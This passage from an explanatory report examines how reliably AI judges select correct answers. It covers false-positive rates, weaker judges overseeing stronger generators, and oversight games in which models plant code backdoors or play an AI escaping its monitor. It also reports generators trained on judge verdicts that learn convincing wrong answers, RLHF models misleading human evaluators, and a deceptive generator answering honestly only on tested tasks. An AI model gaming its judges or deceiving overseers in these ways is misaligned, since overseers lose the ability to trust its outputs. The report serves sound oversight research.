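| 10 | 44% | 36% |
| 100 | 79% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 37% |
| no limit | 100% | 37% |

Judge B effectively sorts candidates into a better group and a worse one, but within each group, B's scores don't predict which candidates are correct. The better group contains 58% of the correct candidates and 25% of the wrong ones. Once the pool almost certainly includes a candidate from the better group, adding more candidates can't improve B's selection. Judge A overlooks most correct candidates, but the higher A scores a candidate, the more likely it is to be correct.

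The odds formula for accepted candidates gives the same limits, because t/f approaches the slope of the ROC curve at the origin as the threshold rises. Judge B's slope there is 0.583/0.25, or 2.33, which raises the odds that an accepted candidate is correct from 0.25 to 0.58, a probability of 37%. Judge A's slope grows without limit near the origin. With a threshold that accepts one wrong candidate in 10,000, Judge A accepts one correct candidate in 100, and the odds become 25 to 1.

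Real judges often use coarse scales. Iyengar proves that the accuracy of best-of-n with such a judge approaches the fraction of correct answers among those given the highest score the judge ever gives. If the officer marks proofs out of ten and half of the proofs she gives a ten are correct, the accuracy of her selections approaches 50% as the pool grows, however well she uses the other marks.

Dorner and colleagues show that sampling more candidates can lower the accuracy of best-of-n only if candidates in some range of the judge's scores are less often correct than candidates with lower scores.

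### Rejection sampling at equal cost

For judges without such a dent, Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples. Suppose a quarter of correct candidates and one sixteenth of wrong ones pass Judge A's threshold. She then reads ten candidates on average before accepting one, and the one she accepts is correct 50% of the time, compared with 44% for best-of-10. Judge B reaches her limit of 37% accuracy after reading 3.2 candidates on average, while best-of-3 gives her 29%.

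Best-of-n does worse than rejection sampling because it always draws n candidates, even if the first is outstanding. Rejection sampling would stop at that first candidate and use the saved samples when the early candidates are poor. Its advantage shrinks as the number of samples grows, and both methods approach the same limit, so rejection sampling saves work but doesn't make the judge more trustworthy.

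The researchers also compared the two methods on GSM8K and MATH-500, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and two larger Qwen3 models as judges. Rejection sampling did better at small budgets, and best-of-n caught up at larger ones. Best-of-n is still easier to run, since the operator knows in advance how many candidates she needs and can draw them all at once. With rejection sampling she has to choose a threshold, and the same threshold can require three samples on one task and three hundred on another.

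### Why small pools don't predict large ones

The table shows that a trial with a small pool reveals little about how judges will perform on a large one. At n = 4, the two judges are one percentage point apart, and an experimenter who only counted correct picks would need roughly 35,000 tasks per judge to detect that difference reliably. At n = 10, the gap is large enough to detect with fewer than 600 tasks per judge.

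Dorner and colleagues prove a much stronger result. For any n and any judge whose accuracy approaches a limit below 100%, there are two other judges whose accuracy almost matches the first judge's up to that n, but one's accuracy eventually approaches 100% and the other's approaches zero. A rare kind of candidate that outscores all others is enough to cause this difference. Like the one bad plan in 1,000, it hardly ever appears in small pools but nearly always wins in very large ones, so accuracy there depends on whether such candidates are correct. An operator who knows that the judge's curve has no dent can rule out a collapse, but still can't tell whether accuracy will level off or approach 100%.

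Something similar happened with real judges. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B did equally well as judges with few samples, but their performance diverged with more.

Rare high scorers also mean that measuring accuracy directly at a large n takes many generated answers. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) calculates how many are needed to establish the whole accuracy curve up to some n. For 100 questions, up to 64 candidates each, and a margin of about three percentage points at every n with 95% confidence, a standard design needs 192,000 answers. The paper's own method, which revisits every question and measures how much the picks vary within each, needed 79,133. Every method has to draw many answers, because one that appears once in about 700 draws and outscores everything else would be in nearly 9% of pools of 64, and an auditor has to draw enough to rule it out.

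Ground truth is usually the scarcer resource, but less of it is needed. If the auditor goes through a pool in order, a candidate can win at some n only if it beats every earlier score. When scores don't tie, a pool of 64 or 100 contains about five such candidates on average. The foundation could therefore estimate how the officer would do at every n up to 100 by having specialists referee about five proofs per lemma, though a precise estimate would require many lemmas.

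Forecasting sometimes works when the operator has measured the judge directly, rather than only the judge's results at small n. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) predicts best-of-n quality from four measurements of the judge and one constant fitted to the results of perfect selection. Over 15 combinations of task and judge, with up to 30 candidates, the predictions were off by 2.9% on average. Iyengar had less success beyond the range of his labelled data, where his forecasts for picking the top score were no better than a simple fitted curve. His method still chose well between ways of spending a fixed budget, including how many samples to draw, because it only had to rank the options correctly. It lost at most 0.8 percentage points compared with the best choice in hindsight.

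### From pairs to pools

Many tests of judges use pairs of outputs, and judges who do tolerably well on pairs can do much worse on pools. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, took records of AI research agents at work, along with their final reports, and planted a single flaw in each. The judges, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored the original and the flawed version separately. Even the best judge gave the original a higher score in only 46% of pairs with a reasoning flaw, 55% with a flaw in tool use and 48% with a flaw in the report. (Ties counted as failures, so a score below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.)

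When a judge had to find the original among four to seven flawed versions, accuracy fell further, and it fell most for flaws in the research process. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a judge who guesses is right half the time on pairs but at most a fifth of the time here. The drop therefore doesn't show that judges become less perceptive in larger pools, but an operator who assumes that her picks from a larger pool will be as accurate as the judge's pairwise choices will expect too much.

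In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026), selecting answers with a judge seems to have added almost nothing to a majority vote. The judge, a model with seven billion parameters, chose among four answers to each of 30 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents. It was correct on three questions (10.0%), compared with four (13.3%) for the first sample and six (20.0%) for a majority vote. The judge therefore did worse than no judge, but only one question separated it from the first sample. On two larger sets, of 300 and 500 questions, it beat the majority vote by 0.3 and 1.0 percentage points, which is within the noise.

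### What to test before deployment

A useful test measures the quality of the answers the judge selects, under the conditions in which it will work. The test needs ground truth that nobody has used to train the judge or adjust its instructions. If the operator also uses the results to choose n or a threshold, she should check that choice on fresh tasks, because the setting that scores best on one batch does so partly by luck.

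The test pools should be as large as the ones the judge will select from. A foundation that intends to give the officer 100 proofs learns little from watching her choose between two. If it can't afford to have specialists check every proof in many full pools, they should at least check the proofs she scores highest.

The candidates should come from the generator that the operator will use, on tasks of the intended difficulty. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive how far an imperfect judge falls short of perfect selection. For a judge who accepts or rejects, with no limit on the number of samples, their result implies that she closes a fraction

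p(t − f)/s

of the gap between a random pick and a perfect one, where s is the share of candidates she accepts. The officer, with t = 88% and f = 20%, closes 63% of the gap when half the proofs are correct but only 9% when 3% are. A foundation that tested her on easy lemmas would badly overrate her, even if her error rates stayed the same on hard ones.

The operator also needs baselines for the judge's picks. Comparing them with random picks shows whether the judge helps at all, and comparing them with a majority vote shows whether she adds anything to what the samples already agree on. For proofs and plans there may be nothing to vote on, since no two are alike, and random picks are then the minimum comparison. The test report should include how often the judge's top candidates tied, because choosing among tied candidates is guessing.

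How much ground truth an operator needs depends on what they want to know. In Landesberg's data, labels for a tenth of the 5,000 prompts put GPT-5's recovery between 17% and 29%, which was enough to establish that it beat a random pick. Acting on the picks requires much stronger evidence. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the officer's picks are wrong, the foundation would need about 300 refereed picks with no errors.

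### When nobody has the answers

This test needs ground truth, so the foundation can run it only on lemmas that specialists can referee. But it needs the officer most for lemmas that they can't referee or don't have time for.

One substitute is to test the judge on older or easier tasks with known answers. This assumes that the judge's ROC curve is the same on the new tasks. A small test is also least accurate at the left end of the curve, which matters most. Another substitute is to create ground truth by damaging good outputs, as Wang and colleagues did, or to hide answers of known quality among the candidates. The tester then knows which version is worse without solving the task. But people can only plant flaws they have thought of, and a generator's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

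Specialists' verdicts have a similar gap. If the specialists also miss an error in a proof, they record the proof as correct, and when the officer picks it, the test counts her pick as a success.

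## What changes when the generator is stronger than the judge

A foundation that has tested its officer on one generator's proofs will eventually switch to a stronger generator. The new one writes more correct proofs, but its wrong proofs may be harder to catch. Whether the officer's picks get better or worse depends on which change is larger. Studies that seem to disagree about this often measure different quantities under the same name.

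### Two meanings of "more false positives"

"More false positives" can mean that a wrong answer is more likely to pass the judge (higher f) or that a passing answer is more likely to be wrong (lower precision). A stronger generator can raise f and precision at the same time.

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers, whichever generator wrote them. The last column shows how far the judge closes the gap between a random answer and one certain to be correct.

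| Generator and task | Solve rate | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Precision | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak generator | 20% | 5% | 83% | 78% |
| Strong generator | 70% | 30% | 88% | 60% |
| Strong generator, hard task | 20% | 50% | 32% | 15% |

A wrong answer from the strong generator is six times as likely to pass as one from the weak generator, yet the strong generator's passing answers are more reliable, mostly because 70% of its answers were right before judging. The judge raised accuracy by 18 percentage points, compared with 63 for the weak generator. Part of that difference is unavoidable, since the strong generator had only 30 points left to gain, but the judge also achieved a smaller share of the possible gain.

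If the judge's rate of accepting correct answers (t) stays the same, the odds formula implies that precision rises when the odds of a correct answer grow by a larger factor than the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers (f). Here the odds grow about ninefold and f grows sixfold, so precision rises. If the judge had accepted more than 47% of the strong generator's wrong answers, that generator's accepted answers would have been less reliable than the weak generator's.

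On the hard task, the strong generator is right no more often than the weak one was on the ordinary task, and its mistakes are much harder to catch, so only 32% of its accepted answers are correct. The weak generator might do no better on hard tasks. If it solved 2% of them and the judge still caught 95% of its mistakes, 28% of its accepted answers would be correct. But an operator who tested the judge on ordinary tasks would expect 88% of the strong generator's accepted answers on the hard task to be correct.

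### Programs that pass the tests

Stroebl and colleagues also found that, among programs that passed the original HumanEval tests, those from weaker models failed the fuller tests more often. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families, and they found the same trend on MBPP, another set of simple Python tasks. They suggest that weaker models understand the tasks less well and tend to write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests.

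Iyengar computed f instead, using the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released. It rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot, to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and its f was 0.97 across 17 models, and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP. He calls this a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but their correlation was negative, because they counted wrong programs as a share of those that passed.

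Both findings can be true of the same programs. Suppose 10% of Vicuna-7B's programs and 90% of GPT-4o's are correct (invented figures), and every correct program passes the tests. With Iyengar's values of f, 12% of Vicuna's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's.

In Iyengar's figures, Vicuna's wrong programs hardly ever pass the tests, which also counts against the suggestion that weak models' wrong programs are especially likely to pass. A larger share of Vicuna's passing programs are wrong probably just because it writes so many more wrong programs.

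The rise in f may mean that stronger models write subtler bugs, but it could also occur because the few problems they fail on include those with the least thorough tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that a subset of problems with poor tests accounted for most of the effect they measured. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to compare generators on the same problems.

### Fifteen models judging one another

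*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 14 open models of 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o. Each of the 15 models judged answers from all 15. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in reasoning about texts, logic and science. Every generator answered every problem 64 times. A judge saw eight of these answers, half of them correct where possible, and reasoned in writing about each one before marking it correct or incorrect. To measure f, the study used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

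Nearly every judge caught a smaller share of errors as the generator improved. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. Because its true-positive rate can't exceed 100%, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by at most 3.1 for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen3. If the operator wants 90% of accepted answers to be correct, Qwen3-32B must be right at least 88% of the time without a judge.

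Zhou and colleagues read individual cases to see why. Weak generators made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. Strong generators tended to miss something early, such as one case of an argument, and then reason consistently from the mistake, so the solution was wrong but well organised. A separate language model checked solutions from all the generators and found fewer surface errors in the stronger generators' solutions.

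The difficulty of the problem had little consistent effect on f, but judges accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems. They often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, and on hard problems their own solutions were often wrong. Such a mistake appeared in 39% of the cases where a judge rejected a correct answer to a hard problem. The precision of 32% in the last row of the table above is therefore too high, because it was calculated for a judge who still accepts 95% of correct answers. If she accepts 70%, precision falls to 26%.

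The case for weak judges depends on a judge being able to check an answer she couldn't have produced. A judge who checks by solving the problem again gives up this advantage. Averaged over all problems, judges that were better at solving problems were also better at checking answers. On hard mathematics problems, even the more capable judges levelled off at about 65% accuracy, with correct and wrong answers weighted equally, compared with 50% for guessing.

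Zhou and colleagues then measured how much a judge helps by comparing a random answer that the judge accepted with one drawn from all the answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gain was largest for weak and medium-strength generators. Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points without a judge and by 2.5 with one. That result is from only 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, and over whole benchmarks most such gaps shrank by 30% to 50%. This is useful to someone who wants to save money by pairing a small generator with a capable judge, but oversight needs a weak judge to work with a stronger generator.

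A better judge did not help much with strong generators either. On their answers, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B gave similar gains as judges, never much above ten percentage points. This is partly the ceiling again, because a strong generator leaves less room for improvement.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and every model in the main experiment is now well behind the best current models. A current judge would probably catch many of the errors that these judges missed, so 83% isn't an estimate of current judges' false-positive rate. The direction of the effect is better supported, because Zhou and colleagues saw it again with reasoning models and with a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

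### Harder to catch, or just scored higher

A judge might accept more wrong answers from a strong generator because she can no longer tell them from correct ones. Or she might rate everything the generator writes more highly, correct or not. In that case, she can get her old error rates back by being stricter.

Iyengar compared how 19 reward models had scored wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and from the weaker 8B version. With a fixed threshold, the stronger model's errors passed more often for 16 of the 19 judges. He then reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. After that, the stronger model's errors passed more often for 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. For these judges, the stronger generator had raised the scores of both correct and wrong answers.

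The same thing could explain much of what Zhou and colleagues found. Suppose a judge's impressions of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the judge accepts 90% of a weak generator's correct answers and 32% of its wrong ones. If a stronger generator improves all these impressions by the same amount, so that the judge accepts 83% of wrong answers, the judge also accepts 99.7% of correct ones. In the experiment, judges did accept nearly 100% of the strongest generators' correct answers. But they gave verdicts without scores, so we can't tell from the published rates whether a stricter standard would have restored their ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

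To move the threshold, an overseer like the foundation would need some proofs from each new generator that the overseer already knew to be correct, on lemmas of the right difficulty. If the judge is a test suite that simply passes or fails a program, there is no threshold to move.

Best-of-n avoids the problem as long as all the candidates come from one generator. If every score goes up by the same amount, the ranking and the pick stay the same. Mixed pools are riskier, because a wrong answer from the stronger generator may outscore a correct one from the weaker. Iyengar's result is also narrow. It covers two generators from one family and a threshold that most correct answers pass, whereas best-of-n with a large pool depends on the highest scores.

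In their 2022 experiments on overoptimisation, Gao and colleagues compared their usual generator, with 1.2 billion parameters, to one with 6 billion, using the same small reward model as the judge. The larger generator started with better answers and gained less from selection. The true quality of the selected answers peaked at almost the same selection pressure for both, though the researchers had expected the larger generator to overoptimise sooner. The gap between the judge's score and the true score, which shows how far selection exploits the judge's errors, was also nearly the same. Results were similar with a judge of 3 billion parameters.

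This is mildly reassuring about best-of-n, but the comparison covers only two generators, one five times the size of the other. The reward model that supplied the "true" scores was no larger than the bigger generator, so its scores may not have reflected that generator's subtler faults. Neither generator was capable of manipulating the judge on purpose.

### Games against a stronger opponent

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied generators with instructions to beat their overseers. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent:

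- In Mafia, five villagers discuss and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the overseer picks one.
- In Backdoor Code, the opponent alters a working program so that it fails on one chosen input, and the overseer has to say whether the program contains a backdoor.
- In Wargames, the opponent plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the overseer plays its monitor, and a third model decides what happens.

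They measured general ability by each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, which comes from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. A lead of 400 points means that people should prefer the stronger model in about ten comparisons out of 11. Each model also received two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. If these are G for the overseer and H for the opponent, then

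probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The researchers fitted lines to show how G and H change with general ability, then used them to estimate how well a trusted model could oversee one rated 400 points higher. They allowed oversight in stages, with the trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each work 60% of the time all succeed only 22% of the time. Even with the best number of stages, the estimated success rates were 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A judge who guesses wins half of all debates, so the figure for Debate is hardly better than the others.

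These figures are extrapolations from models whose ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The calculation also treats the stages as independent. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, and current systems are far more capable in both roles.

The size of the gap between opponent and overseer may not be the best way to describe what went wrong. In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better, but more capable opponents hardly did. If the fitted lines are right, success in those games depends mainly on how good the overseer is, and little on how far ahead the opponent is. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won much more often, while stronger overseers did only slightly better.

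But stronger opponents won at Backdoor Code because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to escape notice, so f stayed about the same, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' experiment it rose steeply. Perhaps a deliberate backdoor in a short program is easier to notice than an honest mistake in a solution. Engels and colleagues say that many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person. Models better at hiding flaws could give a different result.

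### Can people check what they could not have produced?

All these experiments use tasks whose outcomes the researchers could determine themselves. People who worry about much more capable AI disagree about whether checking would still work on tasks whose outcomes nobody could determine.

In *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human checking couldn't make a *pivotal act* safe. A pivotal act is roughly a single use of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that ends the danger from other AI systems. He holds that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use only after being checked. A plan that achieves what people can't must rely on something they don't know, if only the fact that these actions lead to that result, so they can't work out all its consequences. The AI could also choose outputs to deceive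 them. He argues that you could fully check everything an AI proposed only if it were much weaker than you in that field, because you couldn't fully check the proposals of a person of your own ability who was trying to fool you.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He thinks it doesn't fit experience in research and development, where verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

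People disagree about how much easier it is to evaluate work than to produce it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that a paper may take him months or years to write, while he can tell in a couple of hours whether someone else's is any good. Aaron Scher replies in *Note on something from the superalignment section of Leopold Aschenbrenner’s recent blog* that bad papers have misled whole fields for years, as in psychology's replication crisis. Aschenbrenner thinks evaluating is easier than generating, but he concedes that GPT-3 couldn't reliably detect a malicious GPT-4.

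Yudkowsky is right only if every output powerful enough to remove the danger is impossible to check, and if safety must come from one such output instead of building up from many smaller ones. Christiano rejects the second condition. He expects AI systems to speed up alignment research well before they become catastrophically dangerous, by proposing ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting changes. People could check that work piece by piece, and no single piece would have to remove the danger on its own.

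Christiano's position also has a gap, because a task can be easy to check but hard to check *reliably*. The foundation officer can read a proof in an afternoon that she could never write, but she still accepts one wrong proof in five. For selection to work, her false-positive rate must be low enough for the task, and it must stay low when the generator is much stronger than she is and perhaps trying to deceive her.

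The experiments bear mainly on the claim that checking is easier than inventing, and they give some evidence against it. Zhou and colleagues' judges missed more errors as generators improved, and often checked answers by solving the problems again, which is no easier than generating. But those judges were models working alone on a single answer, without tools or experiments. In most research, checking includes building the thing and seeing whether it works, which may be a large part of why checking seems so much easier than inventing. Yudkowsky's argument, however, is about plans that nobody can test first, because the first attempt decides the outcome.

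The experiments cannot establish that every decisive output is uncheckable, however many judges fail. A single checkable output that decisively reduced the danger would refute the claim, but nobody has a decisive output to test. The experiments also don't show whether many small, checkable contributions would be enough.

The two agree on more than the quotations suggest. Christiano doubts that any reward function is safe for an arbitrarily capable AI to optimise as hard as possible. He is most hopeful about training in which the reward function becomes more capable alongside the AI. For selection, this would mean that an officer whose judgement stays the same can rely on her picks only up to some level of generator capability. The foundation would have to improve her judgement or give her help before using a stronger generator.

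## Outputs that convince the judge without being correct

An officer whose judgement never changes may still start to accept more wrong proofs, because it matters why a generator's mistakes look right. Convincing mistakes can arise in three ways:

- By chance. The generator makes ordinary mistakes, a few of them happen to look right, and selection finds those few.
- Through training. Earlier training rewarded the generator for outputs that some judge approved, so more of its mistakes now look right.
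- On purpose. The generator writes a wrong proof in order to get it accepted.

The officer can limit chance errors by reading fewer proofs. That doesn't help if training has made the generator's mistakes more convincing, since even the first proof she reads is more likely to fool her. Testing her on that generator's proofs would reveal her higher error rate, but a generator that deceives on purpose could pass the test by writing honest proofs of the test lemmas and saving its false ones for lemmas that nobody can referee.

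### The worst-case false-positive rate

The false-positive rate f is an average over the wrong answers that one generator happens to write. Let a(x) be the probability that the judge accepts a particular wrong answer x, and let g(x) be the share of the generator's wrong answers that are x. Then

f = Σ g(x) · a(x).

Training can change g while the judge stays the same. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical paper on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, therefore defines a worst-case rate, f*, as the highest acceptance rate that any distribution of wrong answers can reach. This equals the judge's acceptance rate for the most convincing wrong answer, because an average can't exceed the largest value of a(x), and a generator that writes only that answer reaches this value.

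The average, f, is a poor guide to f*. Suppose one officer never notices a certain kind of gap, which a fifth of the wrong proofs contain, but catches every other mistake. A second officer has no such blind spot but is careless, and has a one-in-five chance of passing any wrong proof. Both have an f of 20%, but f* is 100% for the first officer and 20% for the second.

If both officers accept 88% of correct proofs, a proof's odds of being correct are multiplied by 4.4 when the careless officer accepts it, whatever wrong proofs the generator writes. But if the generator's wrong proofs all contain the gap that the other officer misses, the multiplier for her acceptance falls to 0.88, which makes it weak evidence *against* a proof. Aksu proves that a series of independent checks can still make answers reliable against an adversarial generator if t/f* is above one for every check.

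Ordinary testing can't put a useful upper limit on f*. Even if the officer catches every wrong proof in a large test, there may be another she would accept every time. An upper limit has to come from knowing how the judge works. A sound proof checker, for example, rejects every invalid proof, however the prover found it. Aksu notes that learned reward models often give no such guarantee.

Even when the judge accepts only a small fraction f of wrong answers, the worst case is not far out of reach. Suppose she always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and the generator stops writing the wrong answers she rejects while keeping the others in their old proportions. All its wrong answers now pass, and their distribution has moved by −log f nats. For an f of 1%, that is 4.6 nats, about the optimization pressure of best-of-270 sampling. Reducing f to 0.1% adds only another 2.3 nats.

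### Best-of-16 with a hidden check

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026; not the lead author of *Variation in Verification*) measured the gap between the share of answers that a judge approves and the share that are correct. The method, a *hidden-anchor audit*, compares every answer with a known solution or a set of tests that appears in no prompt and is not used in training.

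One experiment involved no training. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, then judged them without running them. For each problem, Zhou picked at random among the programs the judge had approved. Going from one sample per problem to 16 widened the gap between the judge's approval rate and the picks' pass rate on hidden tests from 20 to 58.8 percentage points. The pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%, so the approval rate must have risen from about 47% to about 88%.

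This judge was somewhat useful on individual programs, accepting about 88% of correct ones and 45% of wrong ones in a separate audit. At a solve rate of 30%, an accepted program would be correct 46% of the time. The programs picked from 16 candidates were correct much less often, probably because extra attempts mostly add approvals on the hard problems, as in the HumanEval experiment.

Zhou then had other models judge the same 1,920 programs. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the gap at 16 samples fell to 37.8 points. For some judges, the gap depended mostly on the wording of the instructions. Llama-3.1-8B approved fewer picks than were correct when given a strict prompt, for a gap of −10.6 points, but its gap was 72.2 points with a more lenient prompt.

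### Training on the judge's verdicts

In Zhou's main experiment, the generator also learned from the judge. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and judged them itself. It then trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers to make answers like the accepted ones more likely. The generator had to answer in a short fixed format without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers to study.

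Over two rounds of training, the share of answers to the test problems that the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91%, and its true-positive rate stayed at about 96%. As a result, the factor by which an approval raised the odds that an answer was correct fell from about 1.5 to less than 1.1.

The wrong answers that the judge accepted were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors. They were also shorter on average than before, so the generator hadn't simply learned to pad. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones, the gap stayed the same and accuracy rose by three points. The judge's verdicts, not the training method, therefore caused the rise in approval.

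Judges not used in the training also accepted more of the model's wrong answers afterward. The rate rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B. Zhou also tried an ensemble that accepted an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all did. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the run the paper highlights, and 65% on average over three runs, because judges tend to miss the same errors. Training had created many of these errors. Of the 255 answers that all three judges accepted only after training, 117 replaced answers that none had accepted.

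With Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, the judge's approval rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, saw a similar rise with reinforcement learning, in 12 pairings of a small generator with a fixed judge on GSM8K. The judges' false-positive rates started between 16% and 56% and ended between 47% and 99%. No generator's average accuracy on new problems rose by more than four percentage points, and some fell sharply. With a one-billion-parameter judge, one generator's accuracy dropped from 33% to 2%, while the judge's approval rate rose from 62% to 100%.

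Better judges were more robust, but even the best, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers. Twelve pairings were too few to establish whether the judge's own quality matters more than its advantage over the generator. In all but one, the judge was at least as large as the generator, so the experiment doesn't establish how much worse the results get when the judge is weaker than the generator.

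### A ceiling on the gap

The gap between approval and truth can't grow without limit. With a solve rate of p, the judge approves a share pt + (1 − p)f of the answers, so

gap = (1 − p)f − p(1 − t).

Since f is at most 1 and the term after the minus sign is never negative,

gap ≤ 1 − p.

At worst, the judge approves every wrong answer. The table compares this ceiling with Zhou's results, using each generator's accuracy before training as p.

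| Generator and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap (points) | Gap after training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 21% | 79 | 74 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 32% | 68 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, variant of GSM8K, with reasoning | 84% | 16 | 9 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89% | 11 | −4 |

The bound holds by arithmetic because a judge can't approve more than 100% of answers, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. If p is accuracy before training, the bound could fail, but only if training made the generator less accurate. The informative result is how close the gap came to the ceiling when accuracy was low.

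The gap can be small even when the judge is unsound, if the generator makes few mistakes. When Qwen3-4B was allowed to reason, the gap was only nine points, but the judge still approved 54% of the wrong answers. If the same generator were right only 20% of the time on harder problems, and the judge still approved 54% of wrong answers, the gap could reach 43 points.

### Making the judge answer first

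Zhou first told the judge to work out the answer itself and to reject the candidate when unsure, but Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the trained generator's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write its own final answer before comparing it with the candidate, and to accept only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the candidate. Hiding the candidate until the judge had finished worked about equally well, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

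To see why this works, suppose the judge reaches its answer independently of the candidate and accepts only an exact match. It can then accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake, which can't happen more often than it makes mistakes at all. So

f ≤ 1 − a,

where a is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the candidate got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at 7%. Its rate of 71.9% under the earlier instructions was ten times that, and Zhou concludes that seeing the candidate had swayed the judge's own solution.

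That may not be the whole explanation. The ordinary judge had to reply with two scores and a short explanation in at most 256 tokens (word fragments), which left it little room for working. Requiring an answer first makes the judge do the calculation, and the final decision is then determined by the matching rule instead of the judge. Either change could account for part of the improvement.

The experiment also used a judge that was stronger than the generator, the reverse of the usual situation in oversight. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge that could reason, but only about 20% as a generator that couldn't. An overseer with such a judge doesn't need the generator, since she could submit the judge's own answers.

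The same bound guarantees almost nothing for a weak judge. If the judge can solve 10% of the tasks, the bound allows a false-positive rate of up to 90%, and the judge will accept only about 10% of the correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, having the judge answer first reduced the gap at 16 samples from 37.8 to 22.7 points for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 58.8 to 63.7 points. The uncertainty range for the 58.8 figure is about 51 to 67, so the increase may be noise, but there is no sign that answering first helped.

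A judge can guard against convincing but incorrect outputs by comparing them with her own answer, but only if she can produce one. This seriously limits the remedy's use for oversight. For example, a foundation officer who can't prove a lemma has nothing to compare the candidate proofs with.

Before reading any proofs, she could still work out what the lemma implies in one simple case and commit to rejecting every proof whose argument gives a different result there. Zhou leaves checks like this to future work, giving tests and written criteria as examples. The check would catch only errors that show up in the cases she can work out.

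The study is also limited by having a single author and no model with more than 14 billion parameters. The main experiment prevents the generator from reasoning, and several results, including the 1.2%, come from only 128 problems. Exact matching requires tasks with short final answers. The LiveCodeBench experiment is better evidence about selection because it lets the generator reason freely and needs no training.

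### People with three minutes per answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training against a judge also produces errors that fool people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a generator learns to score highly with a reward model that imitates human verdicts. The researchers trained one model to choose between two answers to each question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They trained another to write programs, rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. Human evaluators in a pilot study had also relied on a few simple tests.

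Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

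The researchers compared false-positive rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate. Afterward, their outputs contained more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test an evaluator wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't getting lazier.

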